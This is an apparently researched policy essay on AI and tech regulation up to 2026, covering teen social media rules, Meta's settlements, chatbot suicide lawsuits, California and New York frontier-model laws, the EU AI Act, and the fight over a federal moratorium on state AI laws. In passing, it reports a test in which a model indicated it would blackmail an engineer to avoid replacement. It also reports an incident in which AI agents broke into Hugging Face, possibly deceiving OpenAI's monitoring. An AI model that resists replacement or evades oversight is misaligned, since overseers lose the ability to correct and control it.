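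These results are early. The Newcastle study is small, and eSafety's figures compare two points in time without a control group of similar children not covered by the ban, so other changes could account for part of the difference. Malinauskas had expected children to find ways around the law and argues that they use social media less than they otherwise would. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reported that the government likens the ban to minimum drinking ages. By that comparison, the ban can be worth having even if many teenagers get around it, but that doesn't excuse platforms that never check ages.

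Australia's Parliament passed tougher enforcement rules in September 2026, and opponents are challenging the ban in the High Court as a violation of the right to political communication. Distrust of companies got the ban passed within months, but the ban relies on those same companies to check their users' ages, and the public can't easily see how well they do it. Public anger about AI could likewise lead to a testing requirement that companies technically satisfy with weak tests.

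### State laws in court

Many American states passed their own laws while Congress argued. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has sued to block many of them. In March 2025, a federal judge struck down an Arkansas law that required age checks and parental consent for social media accounts. But three months later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. According to National Law Review, many state laws on minors took effect in 2026 and still face challenges.

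In 2022, California passed a law requiring companies to report on the risk that their products would expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce it. A federal appeals court kept that requirement blocked in 2024 because it found that making companies give opinions about lawful content probably violated the First Amendment. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a law requiring it to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The argument would be weaker if the law required measurements, such as how often a model completed a simulated cyberattack.

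### The jury trials of 2026

Families and state attorneys general have made more progress in court than campaigners have in Congress. Federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers sued over features the companies designed, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The Niskanen Center called these lawsuits perhaps the most consequential result of the techlash and compared them with the 1990s cases against tobacco companies.

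Juries ruled against Meta twice in two days (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). On March 24, a New Mexico jury found the company liable in a case about harm to children, which led to combined penalties of $942 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. In June, the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026).

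Six million dollars is trivial for Meta, but the case was a *bellwether*, a trial meant to show how juries might decide thousands of similar lawsuits. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won the same amount, the total would be $18 billion. Many might well lose or win less, but a company has to consider the possibility of that total.

Companies have mostly settled since then. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trials settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen settled with every company. By early November, all four companies had settled the case in the second Los Angeles trial. The next bellwether trials should begin in March 2027.

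The largest settlement came in August 2026, when Meta settled with 47 states in the second week of the trial, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) traces the settlement to the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reports, which preceded an investigation by attorneys general from both parties and a lawsuit in 2023. Haugen's documents contributed to a major result without any new law from Congress, but it took five years.

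Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, or at most about $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The changes to its products may matter more. WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also give an independent auditor wide access to information, and the auditor may talk to the attorneys general directly.

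News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) reported in October that the judge had approved the deal, but Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* said in November that it was still awaiting approval.

The settlement also addresses a concern raised in the safety debate, that a company acting alone may fall behind its rivals. According to PBS, about $5.3 billion of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar features. Meta's limit for teenagers would fall to one hour if its main competitors joined, which Meta's chief legal officer publicly urged them to do. A company that must follow a rule has good reason to want its competitors to follow it too, even if it once opposed the rule. Safety advocates might likewise gain an ally if they could first get one large AI laboratory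 bound by a rule.

Settlements have a drawback for reformers, however. Trials put executives under oath and make internal documents public, which can produce the next scandal. When a company settles before its head testifies, the public doesn't hear that testimony.

### Teenagers who died after using chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to artificial characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

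Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley in September 2025. A month earlier, the public had learned of an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within about a year of the first lawsuit, the campaign against chatbots had the support of bereaved parents and politicians in both parties, as well as a leaked document to cite. The campaign against social media had taken much longer to reach that point, and its lawyers and politicians could apply what they had learned to chatbots.

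A few lawsuits are not enough to estimate how often chatbots contribute to suicide. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, some of them already in distress, and chatbots may also have steered some users toward help. The families' narrower legal claim is that a safer design would have prevented particular deaths.

Chatbot makers may have a weaker defense than social media companies, because a platform can say that another user wrote the harmful post, while a chatbot's words come from the company's own product. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's lawsuit proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

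The Raine lawsuit is also about how a leading laboratory tests its models. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for a new model into one week to release it before a Google product. The claim is unproven, but if the case forced OpenAI to disclose how it set the testing schedule, that information would interest people worried about catastrophe as much as people worried about teenagers.

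### What the chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, was among the first state laws on *companion chatbots*, meaning AI systems that can keep up something like a human relationship with a user. It took effect in January 2026, and operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service
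- remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or urging them to engage in sexual conduct
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made

People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version of the bill also required regular outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day that would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless companies could show the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 similarly requires companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person.

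In October 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The House's KIDS Act would make chatbots disclose that they are not human (Turan, 2026, *US House passes bipartisan online child safety bill*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the Senate committee that approved KOSA in August also advanced proposals on chatbots. None of these had become law by December 2026.

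Most of these rules would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Requiring a chatbot to remind users to take breaks doesn't make the model less able to help someone build a biological weapon, and a lab could keep children off its products while training a far more dangerous model. The table compares the provisions that most resemble safety measures.

| Type of rule | Child-safety version | What it would add against catastrophe |
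|---|---|---|
| Testing | Annual outside tests of Meta's system for detecting users' ages | Nothing directly, since the tests don't examine dangerous abilities |
| Incident reporting | Yearly counts of crisis referrals under SB 243 | Very little, because the reports leave out cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Liability | Lawsuits by families, and the right to sue under SB 243 | Some reason to test a model before releasing it |
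| Audit | Meta's independent auditor | A precedent for giving outsiders access to a company's internal information |

The testing requirement comes from Meta's settlement, as the Daily Journal reports.

Liability applies most broadly, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for it in advance. In September 2025, Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over defective AI systems of any kind, not only those that children use. But liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has and no one could sue after human extinction. A company worth $100 billion that could cause $1 trillion in damage would bear at most a tenth of the cost, so it might take too much risk even if courts worked perfectly.

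An audit can find a problem before anyone is hurt, which makes it more useful against rare disasters. Meta's auditor will check features for teenagers, and most of that expertise would not carry over to frontier models, but the legal arrangement does. It requires a large technology company to open its records to an outsider who may speak to the authorities, so AI companies could no longer claim that such access is unheard of.

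### Does child safety open the way to wider AI rules?

Some politicians have already worked on both child safety and the risks of advanced AI. In September 2025, a month before they introduced the GUARD Act, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require government testing of advanced AI systems, including for loss of control. Hawley also demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. Work on one subject evidently didn't prevent California's legislature from finishing the other, since Newsom signed a law on frontier models two weeks before he signed SB 243.

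California's frontier-model law, however, came before SB 243, so SB 243 can't have opened the way for it. Both laws may have passed because the legislature was already willing to regulate technology companies. Hawley and Blumenthal began holding hearings on AI in 2023, before the chatbot lawsuits, and their testing bill has not passed either.

Organizations can use the same strategy as politicians. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, recommends groups that speak for a particular constituency, and praises Encode, a youth advocacy organization, for its work on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Encode has also sponsored frontier-model bills in California. Leicht thinks such groups can give safety proposals political support without the weaknesses of a mass movement, which he expects would drift toward whatever its members were angriest about. The strategy is plausible,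 but Encode is only one example, and a legislator who trusts a group on child abuse may not trust its views on limiting AI training.

The opposing claim is that child safety uses up political attention. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that worrying about one AI danger doesn't make people worry less about others. But Congress has limited time for hearings and votes, and KOSA has taken up a good deal of it since 2022. Politicians who pass a rule about chatbot reminders can also tell voters that they have regulated AI. No study has measured whether hearing this makes voters less interested in stronger rules.

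Bargaining looks like a more immediate danger than exhaustion. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported in June that the Trump administration was negotiating to pass KOSA and federal age verification in exchange for blocking state AI laws. The deal would have used a popular child-safety bill to help remove other AI rules. The negotiations hadn't produced a law by December, but the offer would have tempted parents who had campaigned for years.

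Exceptions for children can have a similar effect without an explicit trade. They are reasonable in themselves, but they give child-safety groups less reason to oppose the rest of a bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI developers, would have barred new state requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting while leaving protections for minors alone. Its Democratic sponsor now wants floor preemption instead, which would set a federal minimum and let states go further.

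In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed freeze on state AI laws after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support for a compromise because she feared for children's protections. The freeze threatened child safety laws along with other state AI rules, so anger about harm to children helped to defend those other rules too.

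## What safety-driven advocacy has achieved

People who campaign against catastrophic risk have helped pass binding laws on frontier models in the European Union, California and New York. They had no bereaved parents or jury verdicts behind them, and no major scandal until 2026. The laws address catastrophe more directly than anything public anger has produced, but American legislators and governors removed many of the toughest requirements before the state bills became law.

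### Experts, officials and bill drafters

For most of its history, the AI safety movement avoided the public. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes advocates who took jobs at frontier laboratories, in government and at think tanks, where they could influence decisions directly. Those in laboratories persuaded managers to set aside computing power for research on keeping AI systems under control. The article credits those in government with much of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and with testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024. It also credits this approach with Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading laboratories to test models.

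Safety-driven advocates mostly persuade officials with research. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of a frontier-model bill, cites a report by nearly 100 experts from 30 countries and a statement on extinction risk signed by several hundred experts and company heads. It also describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology classroom exercise in which students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and a test in which an AI model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. This evidence may convince a legislator who reads it, but it would probably not bring many people to a rally because none of it involves an actual victim.

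Advocates can lose their influence when the officials they persuaded leave office. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office. The EU, under pressure to loosen its technology rules, has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

A statute is harder to undo than an executive order. In California, a legislator is the formal author of a bill, but outside groups called "sponsors" propose it, help draft it and campaign for it. State senator Scott Wiener was the author of both of the state's main frontier-model bills, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) sponsored both, as did Economic Security California Action, a group mostly concerned with economic power. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement, joined them on SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project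 joined them on SB 53. These groups are the policy entrepreneurs in Culpepper and Lee's account, but they did not wait for a scandal to create an opportunity.

### Protest, and the argument over a mass movement

Since about 2023, other campaigners have tried to build public pressure. PauseAI organizes legal protests and asks members to contact politicians about a pause, while Stop AI is more confrontational. In 2025, a few activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strikes. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore.

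The protests have been small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a march on AI companies in San Francisco in March 2026. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

The actions of a few people have also damaged the movement's reputation. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 after a reported threat from someone linked to Stop AI. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The man had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online forum. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

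Campaigners who want a larger movement think advocates have reached the limit of what they can win by persuading officials. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that the safety cause will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with groups that have their own power. He argues that Congress will eventually act on AI, and that the people who have organized by then will shape what it does. Some of the movement's best-known theorists have also moved in this direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who spent years writing mainly for specialists, met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest.

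Others, including Leicht, fear that a popular movement would drift away from catastrophic risk and make experts lose credibility. They also think the movement could turn AI safety into a partisan issue, as happened with climate change in the United States. PauseAI's organizers also worry about partisanship, so they stress messages that appeal to both parties.

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK offers the British campaign against the slave trade as a model that combined the two strategies, with a small group lobbying Parliament while public support grew. The campaign is encouraging because it succeeded even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. But Transformer points out that the ban on the trade came in 1807, 20 years after the abolitionists founded their committee. That is too long to wait for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

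So far, the laws have come from people working with officials rather than from protesters. That doesn't prove protest is useless, because most protests are recent and the groups are tiny. The laws' contents suggest what advocates can and cannot get without much public pressure.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the American bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered companies that spent more than $10 million training such a model further. Before training began, developers would have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a detailed safety plan.

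The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a "critical harm". This covered mass deaths from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered comparable harm from a model acting with little human supervision. Developers would have needed an independent audit every year from 2026. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers planned to train a covered model.

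If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for each later one. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

Legislators softened California's SB 1047 before passing it. An earlier draft would have created a new state division to receive annual safety certifications, which executives would have signed under penalty of perjury. The final version instead required developers to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance. It also held them to "reasonable care", which thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains is the ordinary common-law standard and doesn't require a company to prevent every harm. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed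 the bill in September 2024.

### What the laws that passed require

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires them to:

- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it
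- summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from models they use internally
- give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers inside the company

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

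The law requires a developer to explain how it decides whether a model is too dangerous, but it sets no safety standard and lets the developer choose the threshold. The developer must also describe how it uses outside testers, but it does not have to use any. The most important requirement may be that a developer comply with its own published plan, because it can face a penalty if it does not. A developer could respond by promising less, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change to the plan.

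The committee's staff listed what legislators had removed from SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". An earlier version required independent audits from 2030 and applied to companies with $100 million in revenue. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Legislators also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and public access to risk assessments of models that companies use only internally.

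New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final law kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 has and created an office to oversee developers.

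SB 813, a California law that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, brings back part of the audit idea. A state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The companies they assess can pay them, but the payment can't depend on the result. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, no developer has to hire one, and the law contains no penalties. California will therefore have a list of qualified auditors before it has a law requiring frontier developers to use them, which could make such a law easier to pass. A second bill signed the same day creates a public registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

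The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws. It imposes duties on providers of all "general-purpose" models and extra ones on providers of models that pose "systemic risk". By default, that category includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later added the duties for general-purpose models. According to Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, OpenAI lobbied to weaken the act, and the French company Mistral, which had close ties to President Macron, nearly derailed it.

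| Law | Who has the main duties | Strongest requirement | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Never |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and follow it | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
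| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| SB 813 | Auditors that seek state designation | Meet the state's criteria for independence and expertise | None | January 2027, with criteria due by 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Test models and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

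For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty would be $600 million under the European law and $1 million under SB 53.

### Why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it regulated the wrong models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted a law based more firmly on evidence.

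Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 was that regulating only the largest developers gives people a false sense of security. That objection also applies to SB 53, which he signed even though it has the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. The blogger thezvi didn't believe the explanation at the time, and argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that covered more models.

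The request for evidence is more convincing. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, and SB 53 put some of its proposals into law. The report probably also helped politically, since Newsom could sign a bill based on his own experts' work without admitting that the veto had been a mistake.

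Companies also had much less to fear from SB 53 than from SB 1047. According to the AI Now Institute, large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might". Eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom that they feared for the state's innovation economy. Anthropic, which presents itself as the most safety-minded of the large laboratories, at first opposed the bill. After amendments, it wrote that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this.

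Anthropic supported SB 53, alongside labor unions and civil society groups. But shortly before the final vote, two business groups still opposed the bill, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Some of these groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes. SB 53 therefore did not need the whole industry's consent, but it helped that a leading developer said it could accept the rules and that the others had little reason to oppose them as strongly as before. The legislature noted in the bill that major developers had already adopted safety plans voluntarily, so for them SB 53 mostly turned an existing practice into a legal duty.

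The bill's contents, the companies' positions and the expert report all changed between 2024 and 2025, so comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 can't show which change mattered most. Hochul, who had no earlier veto to justify, too had the ban on risky releases and the large penalties removed from the RAISE Act. This makes it a little more likely that the main problem was the strength of the rules rather than anything specific to Newsom.

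Public opinion doesn't seem to have decided the outcome. Polls that supporters commissioned in 2024 found large majorities for SB 1047, while one commissioned by the Chamber of Commerce found more opposition than support, presumably because the pollsters described the bill so differently. Most Californians had probably never heard of it. Newsom could veto it without expecting much political damage, and nobody had prepared a ballot initiative like Mactaggart's to put before voters if he did. Public opinion may have mattered indirectly in 2025. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as a way to build public trust while still encouraging innovation, which suggests that his staff had noticed the distrust. But it also praised the industry and did not read like a response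 to an angry electorate.

The political atmosphere was different when SB 813 reached Governor Newsom. The bill cleared the legislature on August 30, 2026, four days after the reports on the Hugging Face break-in. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, referred to that week's news of threats from AI agents when he welcomed the signing in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Alarm may have sped up the bill's passage, but the assessments remained voluntary, perhaps because legislators had spent more than a year negotiating a voluntary system and had only days left in the session.

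### How the laws apply to the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in shows how much the compromises in SB 53 can matter. SB 1047 would have required developers to notify the attorney general within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested or because a developer's technical controls failed. The break-in fits that description well, though a lawyer might dispute how much it increased the risk.

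SB 53 defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The AI agents' entry into a software platform does not appear to have killed or injured anyone. The incident might still qualify under the remaining clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. That would depend on what the agents did to OpenAI's monitoring, whether the test was designed to provoke such behavior, and whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

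OpenAI might therefore have had no duty under SB 53's incident rules to tell California about one of the most alarming AI incidents to date. The committee's staff listed limiting incidents to "those that actually result in harm" as one of the concessions to opponents. This change undermines one of the main purposes of incident reporting, which is to learn from near misses before anyone dies.

SB 53 could still be useful in such a case. If OpenAI failed to take precautions promised in its published plan, the attorney general could seek a penalty, and a safety employee who reported the problem as a catastrophic danger would have legal protection. But only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so the law depends on that official having the time and will to act.

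Safety advocates won SB 53, which addresses catastrophe more directly than SB 243, the California companion chatbot law backed by grieving families. But SB 53 has weaker enforcement than SB 243, which lets people injured by a violation sue for themselves.

### Whether safety advocacy serves the companies

Some critics are suspicious of this record because it suits the industry. The AI Now Institute argues that official interest in catastrophic risk drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing and "served to further cement government relationships with the tech industry". Most of the resulting measures were voluntary. The American and British safety institutes developed testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which supplies training data, and critics say governments were in effect asking the industry how it wanted to be regulated.

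Personal ties add to the suspicion. Several leading laboratories grew out of worries about AI risk, and many safety advocates have worked for them or share donors and friends with their employees. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared this to the founders of the three biggest oil companies all being deeply worried about climate change. Activists who fear catastrophe also make the complaint. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US thinks some of his allies wrongly see certain AI companies as "good guys", when all of them are in the same race.

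SB 1047 and SB 53 offer little support for the version of the charge that says large companies want safety rules in order to burden smaller competitors. SB 1047 covered only very expensive models, and most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller competitors avoid costs that large companies must pay. SB 1047 is also a problem for the critics' broader argument. The AI Now Institute calls the bill narrow and condemns companies for fighting it so hard, but they would hardly have done so if such safety rules served their interests.

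The charge is stronger against the laws that passed. If a bill keeps only the duties that leading companies already accept, politicians can claim to have dealt with AI while companies change very little. For example, the AI Now Institute warned in 2025 that the first version of SB 813 would let companies have their models certified as safe and then use the certificate as a shield against lawsuits. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill, according to the California Senate Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final version dropped the shield. A court may consider that a company passed an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Critics who read the details of safety bills can evidently help people who want those bills to work.

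Advocates who accept compromises can reply that the realistic alternative to SB 53 was no law. They had already gotten a stronger bill through both houses, and the governor vetoed it. A major developer's support also made it harder to claim that the new bill would destroy the industry. This is a good argument for accepting SB 53 in 2025, when advocates had little voter support, but a weaker one for accepting the same compromise again if the public becomes angrier, because companies may then have to concede more.

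A weak law is also easier to justify if it is later strengthened. California voters approved a tougher version of the state's privacy law two years after the first. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend every year, from 2027, whether to change which models and developers the law covers. But the department can only advise, and nothing in SB 53 guarantees that the law will be strengthened.

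The dispute between safety advocates and "AI ethics" researchers, who focus on present harms such as biased algorithms, could make stronger laws harder to pass. A Transformer article by a member of the safety camp argues that the dispute mainly helps companies that want no regulation. It cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, which found that two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings on AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. The article also notes that Meta's Nick Clegg, like some ethics researchers, urged policymakers to focus on current problems instead of speculative ones, while Meta was lobbying against strict rules.

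The two camps have often supported the same concrete proposals. According to Transformer, both backed the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order. Labor unions and civil society groups joined safety organizations in supporting SB 53, even though the bill dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk.

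## The fight to block state AI laws

In 2025, safety organizations and people who distrust technology companies both opposed an attempt by Republicans in Congress to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. This is the clearest case of the two forces winning together, but the fight was much closer than the final vote, and the winners agreed more about blocking the proposal than about what AI rules they wanted.

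### What the moratorium would have done

House Republicans put the moratorium in President Trump's tax and spending bill in May 2025. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. States would have had to stop enforcing laws they had already passed, and Congress offered no federal rules in their place.

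The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later wrote that she would have voted no if she had known about the AI section, which PolitiFact put at 450 words. Some supporters of the section had not expected it to pass the House. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called it a "messaging amendment" in MeriTalk's *Obernolte* and said he was "flabbergasted" when it passed.

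Supporters put the moratorium in the budget bill because such a bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation, while most legislation needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster. The Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving federal broadband grants. The Center for American Progress explains that he later added $500 million and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", which satisfied the Senate official who interprets the rules.

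The broadband condition gave opponents a new argument. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that states accepting any of the new money could also lose their shares of $42.45 billion in earlier grants, and The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, publicized the analysis. Axios' *Senate strikes AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators who might have tolerated a ban on AI laws did not want to put popular internet grants at risk.

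### Who opposed it, and why

Populist conservatives opposed the moratorium mainly because they distrusted the companies. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular podcast, gave airtime to the activist Mike Davis, who called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) traces much of this hostility to the belief that social media companies had suppressed conservative speech during the pandemic and around elections. Some also had religious objections. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that he considered it blasphemous to try to create something greater than the human mind.

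State officials opposed the moratorium for a different reason, to protect their own laws and powers. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. The governors wrote that they supported Trump's goal of American dominance in AI but would not give up the power to protect their citizens, a position that does not require distrust of technology companies.

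Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee spoke for children, musicians and conservatives. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024, which bans unauthorized AI imitations of performers' voices, and she feared the moratorium would block it. Child-safety groups had the same fear about state laws on chatbots and sexual images of children. Labor unions and consumer groups also called on Congress to remove the moratorium.

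Safety organizations such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped build the coalition. They had support from one large developer, Anthropic, whose head, Dario Amodei, criticized the moratorium in the New York Times, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. But the moratorium's opponents rarely mentioned catastrophe in public. The blog post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, whose author worries most about catastrophic risk, complains that the debate was almost entirely about other things. Greene came closer than most to mentioning catastrophe when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

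### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

Democrats and their allies held 47 Senate seats and all opposed the moratorium, so they needed four Republican votes to remove it by amendment. According to Woolf, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled. If all three held firm, Blackburn's vote could decide whether the amendment passed.

On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws protecting children and performers, as long as those laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that Blackburn also hoped the deal would help KOSA, her child-safety bill.

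The deal lasted about a day:

1. On Sunday night, LawAI published an analysis arguing that the compromise would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. A ban on AI voice imitations naturally burdens AI more than other technologies, so a court might well find the burden disproportionate.
2. On Monday, advocacy groups sent this argument to Senate leaders. A letter from 130 organizations made the same point.
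3. Bannon and Davis contacted Blackburn's office to change her mind. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, and that he had urged Trump's team to stay silent.
4. On Monday night, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether.

Cruz then gave up and voted for the amendment himself. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

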